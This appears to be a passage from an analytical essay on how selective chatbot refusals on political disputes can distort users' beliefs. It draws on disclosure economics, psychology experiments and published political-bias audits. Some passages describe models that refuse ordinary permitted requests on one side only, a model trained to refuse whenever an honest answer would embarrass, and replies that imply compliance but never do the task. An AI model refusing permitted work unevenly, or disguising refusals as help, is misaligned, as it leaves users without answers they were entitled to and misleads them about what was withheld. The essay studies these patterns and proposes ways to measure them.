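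Even when all of this holds, only her average belief is protected from distortion. If everyone in a large town asked the chatbot about a different study and voted for whichever side seemed likelier, 45 percent would vote for the closure and 55 percent against, because everyone who got a refusal would lean slightly against. Without refusals, the vote would split evenly, so the tilt in the chatbot's answers would reduce the vote for the closure, the side it favoured.

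### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good his product is and cannot lie about it, but can keep quiet. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, she concludes that it is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number. Grossman found that even a monopolist whose customers will never buy from him again cannot mislead rational buyers by keeping quiet.

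Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student averages 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades. This lowers the estimate for the remaining silent students to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and so on until nobody has a reason to stay silent.

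Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one she heard. This second case is closer to a chatbot's reply, which has room for only a few arguments and omits most others for lack of space, not to hide them.

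Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In one of his explanations, described by Smith, the manager may have no information and no way to prove it, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or has bad news.

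Smith's formula for what an audience should infer from silence is a weighted average of these two groups. Suppose 25 in every 100 students have no grades to show and are average as a group, at 3.0. The other 75 have grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, so 25 of them are below 2.67, with an average of 2.33. If those 25 stay silent, the silent group is half students with nothing to show and half weak students, and its average is 2.67. A student with a 2.4 is then better off silent, while one with a 2.8 is better off speaking, so the process stops there. Even if only one student in 100 has no grades, about 9 percent of the others are better off silent, and an employer should estimate a silent student's grade at 2.18 rather than 2.0.

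Smith also covers a model in which disclosure has a downside for the speaker. This too stops the unravelling, because someone with moderately good news may not find it worth disclosing. He cites a study of companies' conference calls with investors, in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attributed these refusals to a wish to protect commercial secrets, and silence for that reason is little evidence of whether the news is bad.

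A chatbot that refuses openly meets some of Grossman's conditions, since the user can see that an answer is missing and may have good reason to think the chatbot could have given one. But while everyone knows that an apple seller wants a high price, people disagree about what a chatbot's developer wants. Two users can therefore take the same refusal as evidence against opposite sides.

The pressure to disclose is also missing. The apple seller labels his boxes because silence costs him money. A chatbot's refusal rule is usually set before the user asks, and her suspicion doesn't change it. The developer might relax the rule if it lost enough customers, but answering also brings complaints and hostile headlines. Extreme scepticism protects buyers in Grossman's market because it makes sellers disclose the truth. With a chatbot, the same scepticism may leave users without the truth and with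 a belief that is too low.

Dye's account fits chatbots better, because many refusals have nothing to do with the merits of the refused side. According to Fox Business, Alexa's refusals to promote Trump were fixed replies, so they gave the user no evidence about whether there were good reasons to vote for him. A chatbot doesn't choose silence to get a better price, as Dye's manager does, but the user should still take a weighted average that allows for the share of refusals that hide something and the share that don't. An employer might have a fair idea of how many students lack grades, but the user has almost no way of finding out how often a chatbot refuses for reasons unrelated to content.

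### Refusals that reveal nothing about the answer

Computer scientists who work on privacy have a precise test for whether a refusal reveals information. They study databases of secret numbers, such as salaries, where people may request totals or maximums but must not be able to work out any individual's figure. A program called an auditor refuses any request whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's figure.

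Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, show how such refusals can expose the figures they are meant to protect. Someone asks for the sum of three secret numbers and is told 15. She then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were 9, the auditor could have told her, because she would not know which of the three numbers it was. The only answer that would expose anyone is 5, because three numbers that add up to 15 with none above 5 must all be 5. She can therefore work out from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

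In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50. Shmatikov compares these refusals to Oliver North's, when he declined on his lawyer's advice to answer a question about the Iran-Contra arms deal. People draw conclusions from such a refusal because the right he invoked protects witnesses from incriminating themselves.

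Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, propose a solution in which the auditor decides whether to refuse using only the requests and the answers already given, without looking at the secret data. The person asking has the same information, so she could predict a refusal herself and learns nothing new about the data from it. After giving the sum as 15, such an auditor would have to refuse to name the largest number whatever it was, because for all the asker knows the three numbers might be equal. The auditor therefore also refuses some requests that it could have answered without harm.

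The same test distinguishes two kinds of chatbot refusal rule. Suppose one company's filter blocks any question about a study whose title contains the mayor's name, while another company's filter blocks any reply stating that the closure harmed shops. The first filter blocks favourable and unfavourable studies alike, so its refusals have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she is right to ignore them. If it had blocked the three missing studies in the original example, 8 to 1 would have been correct given the evidence she had, and she would merely have been unlucky. The second filter blocks only unfavourable results, so each refusal should halve her odds.

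A rule based on the request alone can still leave users with arguments from only one side. An example is "Refuse anyone who asks for arguments against the closure." This rule passes the privacy test because a user who knows it can predict every refusal. She therefore learns nothing from a refusal about how good those arguments are, and her opinion of them stays as it was.

Training can also make it hard to tell whether a chatbot's rule for refusing depends on the question or on the answer. Suppose the people who rated its replies preferred a refusal whenever the honest answer would have been embarrassing, and the model learned to refuse questions of that type. The model may then refuse such a question because of its wording alone. But the refusal still tells the user something, because the raters' preference depended on answers she never saw, and she could not have predicted the refusal from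 what she knew.

### A public that receives only some of the results

For decades, the tobacco industry used accurate research to mislead the public. One of its methods was to promote independent studies that happened to suit it. In 1954, its research committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether this method could work by itself, without fraud or bad science.

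In their model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, while B works slightly more often, though the scientists don't know this at first. Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times, share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and update by Bayes' rule. Policy makers, who run no trials, begin sceptical of B and update on results from the scientists they listen to. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those in which B happened to do badly.

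Every result the policy makers receive is genuine. Yet for many settings of the model, the scientists correctly settle on B while the policy makers become almost certain that A is better. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs are highly accurate for a wide range of settings.

The propagandist depends on results that are misleading by chance, and these are less common in larger studies. If B works 55 percent of the time and a scientist tries it 10 times, the formula in Weatherall and colleagues' appendix gives a 26 percent chance of fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists would produce about five such results in each round. The chance of B succeeding in fewer than half the trials falls to about 13 percent with 100 trials per study and below one in a thousand with 1,000, which leaves the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Policy makers are also harder to mislead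 when B is much better than A, or when they listen to more of the scientists. Adding scientists usually doesn't protect them if each policy maker still listens to the same number, because the extra studies give the propagandist more to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war, with scientists pulling policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist pulling them away. The high street example shows how this could happen with a chatbot. Suppose that closing the street does not help shops, but each study has a one in three chance of finding that it does. Out of 100 studies, about 33 are favourable and 67 unfavourable. If the chatbot reports 90 percent of the favourable studies and 60 percent of the unfavourable ones, a reader who ignores refusals hears of roughly 30 favourable studies and 40 unfavourable ones. She still moves towards the truth, though much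 more slowly than if she had seen them all. But if the chatbot reports only 40 percent of the unfavourable studies, she hears of roughly 30 favourable and 27 unfavourable, and further studies will make her surer of the wrong answer. The reader tends to move towards the wrong answer when the chatbot is more than twice as likely to report a favourable study as an unfavourable one. If the studies were more reliable, the gap in reporting would have to be larger to mislead her.

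Selective refusal should therefore do the most harm where the evidence consists of many small, conflicting findings, as in many disputes over social policy. There is less room for error when a single study is decisive and the chatbot reports it.

The model differs from a chatbot in ways that affect how much it proves. The propagandist adds copies of selected results to what the policy makers already hear, so the policy makers may count the same study twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the pattern stayed much the same, but the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. The policy makers also receive no refusals, so nothing alerts them that results are missing. Weatherall and colleagues say that the policy makers update rationally on the evidence available to them, but these policy makers take every result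 at face value. If they knew about the propagandist and allowed for the selection, their beliefs would not be skewed on average. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might adjust in this way, but leave the question to future work.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist, the policy makers' only source, who tries to be fair by sharing one result favouring each treatment in every round. The policy makers still approached the truth, but never faster, and often much more slowly, than when the journalist shared two random results or all of them. The covariance formula explains the delay. If 70 percent of results favour B, the true average score is 0.4, but a journalist who shares equal numbers from each side presents an average of 0. She is more than twice as likely to share any given result against B as any given result in its favour,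 which gives a skew of −0.4.

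## What people infer from answers and refusals

Like the three readers of the ten high-street studies, real people could ignore a chatbot's refusals, allow for them correctly or read too much into them. Economists and psychologists have tested how people treat missing evidence, mostly without chatbots. They withhold some of the evidence and check whether people's estimates allow for the gap.

### Missing numbers

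Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid people at a University of Bonn laboratory to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers that agreed with her guess, and added some that disagreed only if fewer than three agreed. Finally, she estimated the average. All participants knew how the computer chose the numbers and had to answer test questions about it correctly before they could begin.

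In one task, the first number was 150. Anyone who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Someone who averaged only the four numbers she saw would say 130. The 74 people who did the task this way gave an average estimate of 119.4. A comparison group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a "70" in place of each missing one, and their average estimate was 109.8. Both groups had the same information, so the gap of nearly ten points came from leaving two numbers off the screen.

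Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Over eight tasks, the 74 people averaged 0.49, but few of them corrected by half. Among participants who stuck to one method, 87 percent either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. If a town's readers divided the same way over the ten high-street studies, some would be 89 percent sure that the closure helps shops and the rest would be undecided. A survey that reported only the average would show a mild shift that hardly anybody had made.

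When Enke asked directly for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent of people got it right, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. People who went wrong when numbers were missing either thought of those numbers and failed to adjust for them, or didn't think of them. Enke tested both explanations with further groups of about 75 people each.

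In one group, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to remember that each missing number was 100 on average, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see. Two other groups had tasks in which every missing number was 70. One group saw only 130s, while the other saw awkward numbers such as 104, 114 and 148. Correcting for the missing 70s was equally easy in both groups, but the people with awkward numbers ignored the 70s more, by 0.25 to 0.29 on Enke's scale. They seem to have been too busy with the numbers on the screen to think about the missing ones.

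A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer hadn't shown lowered the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. People who had already done six tasks, and had seen the true average after each round, did no better than beginners. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing two other people's answers, but they mostly kept their own. The other two had seen the same selected numbers, so their answers would have revealed different reasoning but no new evidence.

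These results suggest that people will correct least for missing information when the visible material is demanding, and following an argument about rent control takes more attention than averaging four numbers. A chatbot's refusal does appear in the conversation, though, so it may work like Enke's hint. But the hint was useful because participants knew exactly which numbers the computer was hiding, while a chatbot user who remembers a refusal still has to guess what the chatbot withheld.

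### One side of a court case

An older set of experiments comes closer to a real dispute. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases. In one, a drug store had a union official arrested because he would not stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. The students predicted how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments. Some of the students predicting had also read both sides, while others had read only one side or only the background. For every case, the researchers reminded those with partial information that the jurors had seen more.

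Students who had read both sides predicted an average of 11.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors playing lawyers speak for nearly four minutes each. They predicted an average of 9.9 votes for the plaintiff after both speeches, 12.6 after the plaintiff's alone and 7.7 after the defendant's alone. Students given only one side knew this and had no personal stake in the case, but they still leaned towards that side.

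Asking people to predict jurors' votes is a good way to measure the kind of false impression at issue in selective refusal. Researchers can compare the split predicted by someone who heard only one side's case with the actual split among people who heard both.

One-sided information also made the students slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges were 10.4 votes wide on average for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate overall. In a later experiment, 60 percent of the students said they would feel more confident after seeing both sides, so most people seem to know that one-sided information should make them less confident. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how well the available information fits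 together, and it fits together better when people hear only one lawyer's case.

The bias was largest in cases where jurors split evenly and both sides had persuasive arguments. Six cases are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible, because missing one side's arguments makes less difference when that side has little to say. If the pattern holds, people make their largest errors on contested questions.

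As in Enke's experiment, a simple prompt greatly reduced the bias. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side's arguments in each of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half the students rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Their predictions were 2.7 votes higher after reading the plaintiff's side than after reading the defendant's, compared with a difference of 7.1 votes among the other students. Those who gave ratings expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker on average, so the larger bias in the other group probably came from not thinking about the missing side at all.

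The missing arguments in these cases contained no new facts. The students could largely have predicted them from the background, but a newcomer to the rent control debate could not do the same.

### Silence from someone with a motive

In these experiments, evidence was missing because of a computer's rule or a researcher's random assignment. People should be more readily sceptical when someone else has something to gain by withholding it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. If Grossman's argument about the apple seller holds, receivers will assume the worst when a sender withholds information, so senders will have to disclose it.

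The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, so senders had less pressure to disclose than in Grossman's market.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", whereas feedback made no difference in Enke's experiment. Enke's participants may have got too little feedback, since they saw results for only three rounds of two tasks before the main tasks began. A chatbot user is in a worse position than the participants in either study, because nobody later shows her the answer that the chatbot refused to give.

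People also make this mistake when they learn from one another. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, and milder when the players' information was more correlated. Someone who hears about a dispute from friends who asked a chatbot faces a similar problem, because the friends who got answers have more to pass on than the friends who got refusals.

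### How users read a refusal

The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about requests a model was technically unable to fulfil and one about requests that policy forbade. The baseline was a brief refusal without a reason, and the other three styles were factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

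In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. How the model responded largely determined how people felt about the exchange, while the user's actual motive for asking made almost no difference. The best option was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on.

Both studies mainly measure whether people like a reply rather than what they conclude about the subject. A user may be irritated by a curt refusal without changing her mind about rent control, or happy with a polite one that leaves her misinformed. Ratings of single replies also can't capture the effect of several refusals in a row. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, treats refusals as experiences that develop within an interaction, which seems a better approach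 for political disputes too.

Still, the findings suggest that pleasing users can conflict with helping them correct for what is missing. Enke's hint worked because it drew attention to the gap. A blunt "I can't help with that" does the same, but users dislike it. A company that cares about satisfaction therefore has a reason to replace it with a change of subject or a partial answer, which are harder to recognise as refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes replies that imply some compliance but never do what the user asked, and finds them increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Users who don't notice the refusal, like Enke's participants without the hint, have nothing to draw their attention to what is missing.

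The reason a chatbot gives for refusing can suggest something about the topic. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues and sorted the reasons for refusing into four main categories. GPT-4.1 often objected that a passage was too long. Other refusals cited the risk of spreading misinformation. Some cited legal liability, which the researchers doubted was significant for text already on Wikipedia. Some replies offered a paraphrase without the demeaning language.

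A user who believes these explanations will draw a different conclusion from each. She learns nothing about the passage from an objection about length, while a warning about misinformation suggests that the passage is false. A reference to liability makes the topic sound dangerous, and an offer to remove demeaning language implies that something was wrong with the request. Someone who gets no explanation, or doesn't believe the one she gets, may decide that the company is biased. But the researchers treat the reasons only as language that models have learned to use when refusing, so a user who believes a warning about misinformation may doubt a claim for no good reason.

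Many refusals also have a moral tone. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbots' refusals of "unsafe" requests and found that they tend to begin with an apology and then raise the moral stakes. The analysis covers only the refusals' wording, so it can't establish that people feel judged, but it does suggest why someone who asked for an ordinary campaign slogan might come away thinking that her side of the dispute was improper.

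### When one-sided answers backfire

In Enke's and Brenner and colleagues' experiments, people moved towards the side they had seen, but weak evidence for a side can move people away from it. Brown University (2011) reports research by Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow on what they call the weak evidence effect, in which people given weak evidence for a prediction can think it less likely to come true than people given none. One example concerns efforts to reduce carbon emissions through wider use of hybrid and electric cars, and the evidence is a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid. The credit can only help, but reading about such a small measure may leave people more pessimistic than before.

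A chatbot that refuses to argue for one side and gives only weak arguments for the other could damage the side it does argue for. The amount of damage would depend on the quality of its answers. This effect doesn't show how people value the arguments the chatbot refused to give.

Refusals could also backfire by making the withheld material more attractive. Psychologists call people's resistance to limits on their freedom "reactance". A woman who asks Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump and is told it can't provide them may want to read them even more. She may also decide that the reasons must be good if a large company is keeping them from her. But people can be curious about an argument and still reject it once they have read it, so evidence that they want forbidden material more would not by itself show that they believe it more.

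Neither Enke's experiment nor Brenner and colleagues' could have detected reactance, because no participant was refused a request. Participants had no reason to resent a computer that followed a known rule, or a researcher who had assigned them one side at random. The bias towards visible evidence may therefore be weaker, or even reversed, among people who blame a refusal on political bias. Wester and colleagues found that unexplained refusals are the most frustrating, which suggests that curt refusals are the most likely to provoke reactance, but people who are frustrated with a chatbot don't necessarily agree with the side it wouldn't argue for.

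### Testing uneven refusals directly

To find out which of these effects is strongest, a researcher would have to vary which side of a dispute a chatbot refuses to discuss and measure what people believe about the dispute before and after using it. A chatbot that argues openly for one side would not be a good substitute. If people's opinions moved towards its answers, this would show that they rely on what a chatbot tells them, which is one premise of the argument about selective refusal. But the slanted text could have persuaded them regardless of what the chatbot left out.

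An experiment could use a local dispute that participants know little about, such as the high-street closure, and a familiar one, such as gun control. For each dispute, the researcher would prepare ten accurate arguments, five per side, and check beforehand that readers find the two sets equally strong. The researcher would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Each participant would make ten requests in five matched pairs, in random order.

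| Group | Refusals on side A | Refusals on side B | What the participant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Ten answers |
| Even refusals | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Six answers and four refusals |
| Uneven refusals | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Six answers and four refusals |
| Disclosed refusals | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | The same, plus a notice giving the number of refusals on each side |
| Hidden refusals | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Six answers, with no sign of the other four requests |

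The researcher swaps the two sides for half of each group, so that any general preference for one side cancels out. The refusals all have the same wording and give no reason. Later versions could add reasons to test whether a warning about misinformation lowers people's opinion of the refused side more than a refusal without a reason does.

Before and after the conversation, participants give their own opinion and predict how 100 people who had read all ten arguments would vote. A separate group reads all ten and votes, so the predictions can be checked. After the conversation, participants also say why they think the chatbot refused. They repeat the predictions a week later, because people may remember an argument longer than they remember a refusal.

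The even and uneven groups get the same number of refusals, so a difference between their predictions would be due to the tilt. The uneven and hidden groups get the same six answers, so if their predictions match, people are ignoring the refusals. If the uneven group's predictions are closer to the correct vote than the hidden group's, people are correcting for the refusals. If the uneven group's predictions overshoot the correct vote, people are overcorrecting, whether from suspicion or reactance. The disclosed group would show whether knowing the numbers helps. Individual predictions matter as well as averages, because if half the participants ignored the refusals and the other half overcorrected, the average could look accurate.

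Brenner and colleagues' first experiment gives a rough idea of how many participants are needed. Reading only the plaintiff's side moved the average prediction by one vote in 20, and individual predictions had a standard deviation of about four votes. A researcher would need about 250 people per group, or 1,250 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. The shift might be smaller with a chatbot that still answers one request in five on the refused side. If it were half as large, each group would need about 1,000 people.

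## Refusals that depend on the party or government named

How much refusals can distort people's beliefs depends partly on how uneven the refusals are. Auditors can measure this without surveying people's beliefs, by sending a model paired prompts and comparing the replies. Recent audits have found low refusal rates on American politics, but an overall rate doesn't show how the refusals were divided between the two sides. An audit of requests to criticise governments compared refusal rates for two groups of countries and found a wide gap.

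### How a paired-prompt audit works

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The company chose 150 topics in American politics, from areas such as abortion and police reform, and took two opposing positions on each. It then put every position into nine kinds of task, such as arguing for it, writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story, which produced 1,350 pairs, or 2,700 prompts. One pair concerns the healthcare policies of the Democrats and the Republicans.

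The model answers each prompt in a pair without access to the other. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the replies, one at a time when checking for refusals. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the public version of the test, the grader places each reply on a scale from "literal compliance" to "unhelpful non-compliance", and replies at the far end count as refusals. Warnings and apologies don't count against a reply that does the task.

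The grader compares the two replies in a pair and decides whether either is better or both are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed only if the replies are similarly helpful. It should therefore fail if the model refuses one request and grants the other, but it can pass if the model refuses both equally flatly.

Anthropic tested six models in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97 percent of pairs evenly, followed by Grok 4 at 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent, GPT-5 at 89 percent and Llama 4 at 66 percent. Refusals were uncommon in all six. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.1 and 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

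Readers may reasonably be wary of results from a company whose own model grades its products. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But when most pairs of replies pass, two graders will often agree by chance. The two models scored 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude put more weight than GPT-5 did on whether the two replies matched in substance and presentation.

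At these rates, an individual user would find it hard to form any impression of a tilt. Someone who makes ten political requests to a model that refuses 5 percent of them has a 60 percent chance of seeing no refusals.

#### A test that scores replies one at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two are liberal and two are conservative, and each pair has a mild version and an emotionally charged one. GPT-5 thinking scored the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One kind is "political refusal", in which the model declines to engage without a valid justification under OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says such refusals are rare. The models more often presented political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully than the other or echoed the user's charged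 language.

This is a weaker test of selective refusal than Anthropic's. A refusal that the Model Spec permits doesn't count as bias, and grading one reply at a time can't reveal whether a model applies a permitted rule to only one side. The charged questions also differ in more than their political slant. On the southern US border, the liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative version asks why it doesn't use the army to stop an invasion. If a model refused only the second, the mention of military force could be the reason.

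OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias. Most of those replies have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in a hundred were political, a rate of 0.01 percent overall would be 1 percent of the political ones. That would still be low, but the rate among political replies is more useful to someone who uses ChatGPT to follow an election.

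The test raises the possibility that a chatbot refuses some questions because of their tone, which paired prompts alone would miss. A user who only asks angrily may conclude that her position is unacceptable, when the chatbot would have answered the same question asked calmly. If one side's supporters tend to write more angrily, they would also get more refusals, even under a rule that never mentions politics.

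### What a total refusal rate hides

The scores for 2026 models are similar. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports that Anthropic's evaluations gave Claude Opus 4.7 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96 percent. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document released with the model that describes its safety tests, Anthropic says the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. Neither statement gives a refusal rate for either political side.

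*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a way to train models to treat political opposites alike, but it also reports how often each of several models from five companies refused Anthropic's public prompts. The first two columns of figures in the table come from these results. The last column shows how unequal the refusal rates on the two political sides could be, given those results.

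| Model | Refusals | Pairs not treated evenly | Most unequal split possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 10% | 0% and 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 10% | 0% and 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 18% | 0% and 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 9% | 3.5% and 12.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 47% | 0% and 20% |

Half the prompts come from the left and half from the right, so the overall refusal rate is the average of the two sides' rates. An overall rate of 8 percent, or 216 refusals in 2,700 prompts, could come from 108 refusals on each side (8 percent each) or from 216 on one side and none on the other (16 percent and 0).

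The even-handedness score narrows this range for Gemini. If all its refusals fell on one side, it would have refused exactly one request in at least 16 percent of pairs, and the grader should have marked those pairs as uneven. The grader marked only 9 percent as uneven, so the two refusal rates can differ by at most 9 points, which gives 3.5 and 12.5 percent. The score doesn't narrow the range for the other four models, because the grader marked enough of their pairs as uneven that all their refusals could have fallen on one side. Grok 4.3 had the most uneven pairs, at 47 percent. Refusals can account for at most 20 of those 47 points, so most of the unevenness must come from the quality of its answers.

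These limits assume that the test counts each reply separately and that the grader never passes a pair with a single refusal. The first assumption may not hold. The grader gives a probability that each reply is a refusal, and Anthropic's documentation mentions averaging the two probabilities in a pair before it mentions a cut-off of 0.5. If the calculation runs in that order, a pair with one certain refusal and one certain answer averages exactly 0.5. Tiny differences in the probabilities would then decide whether the test counts a one-sided refusal, which is the pattern a paired test should be best at catching.

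Even the most unequal splits in the table would affect a large public only moderately. If Grok 4.3 refused 20 percent of requests on one side and none on the other, and people asked for both sides equally often, about 56 percent of its answers would support the favoured side and 44 percent the other. A person who read a fair sample of those answers would still see plenty of arguments for both sides.

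The effect would be worse if the refusals were concentrated on a few topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 7 percent is 189 refusals on the full set. Each position appears in nine prompts, so that is enough to refuse every request for one side on 21 of the 150 topics. If the model refused the conservative position on about half of those topics and the liberal position on the rest, an auditor would find almost no difference between its left and right refusal rates. But a student who asked about one of the 21 topics would only get one side's case. The rate by topic therefore matters as much as the rate by party in judging what impression a user could form. Anthropic's averages also give every topic equal weight, although some topics interest the public far more than others.

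Phan and colleagues report only one figure separately for left-wing and right-wing requests. To produce deliberately biased text for part of their study, they told four models to write replies with a hidden left-wing or right-wing slant. GPT-5.5 refused the right-wing instruction, or slanted the reply the other way, in 1.9 percent of cases, mostly on topics involving race and identity. It never did so with the left-wing instruction. With about 500 topics, 1.9 percent is nine or ten replies, and a split of nine to none would be unlikely by chance. None of the other three models exceeded 0.2 percent on either side. However, a model could reasonably refuse to write text with a hidden slant for anyone, so the figure doesn't show how GPT-5.5 treats people who openly ask for a conservative argument.

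### One pair of screenshots and 430 prompts

Most people hear about selective refusal from a single striking pair of responses, as they did with Alexa. Suppose a chatbot declines to improve a user's post praising a Republican senator, then agrees to improve her post praising a Democratic senator. She publishes screenshots of both responses, and thousands of people conclude that the chatbot is biased against Republicans.

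An unbiased chatbot would produce such pairs regularly. If it refuses 10 percent of these requests at random, the chance that it refuses the Republican post and improves the Democratic one is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Out of 1,000 users who made both requests, about 90 would get this result and about 90 would get the reverse.

The screenshots are still some evidence of bias. A chatbot that refuses 15 percent of Republican requests and 5 percent of Democratic ones would refuse the Republican request and answer the Democratic one about 14 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.95). This result is about 1.6 times as likely from the biased chatbot as from one that treats both parties alike, so a reader who thought the two kinds equally likely should move from 50 percent to about 61 percent. The shift should be smaller if people publish only the pairs that seem unfair to their own party. A Republican who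 follows other Republicans would then see dozens of refusals in one direction and none in the other, even if the chatbot treated both parties alike.

Repeating the two requests would account for randomness but wouldn't show whether the difference was related to party. One post may contain an insult or a doubtful statistic, or a filter may react to one senator's name. To draw conclusions about parties, an auditor needs many pairs covering different people, topics and kinds of request.

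The number needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the true refusal rates are 5 percent on one side and 10 percent on the other. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard approximation for the number of prompts on each side is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

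The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the two refusal counts vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the gap. The result is about 430 prompts per side. Because the gap is squared, small differences need many more prompts to detect. To tell 5 percent from 6 percent, the auditor would need more than 8,000 per side.

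With 1,350 prompts on each side, Anthropic's test could distinguish a 5 percent refusal rate from one of roughly 7.6 percent. In practice it is less sensitive, because the nine prompts about the same position are not independent tests. OpenAI's set has about 200 liberal and 200 conservative questions, which would give it a slightly less than even chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 10 percent.

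### Flyers and poems about governments

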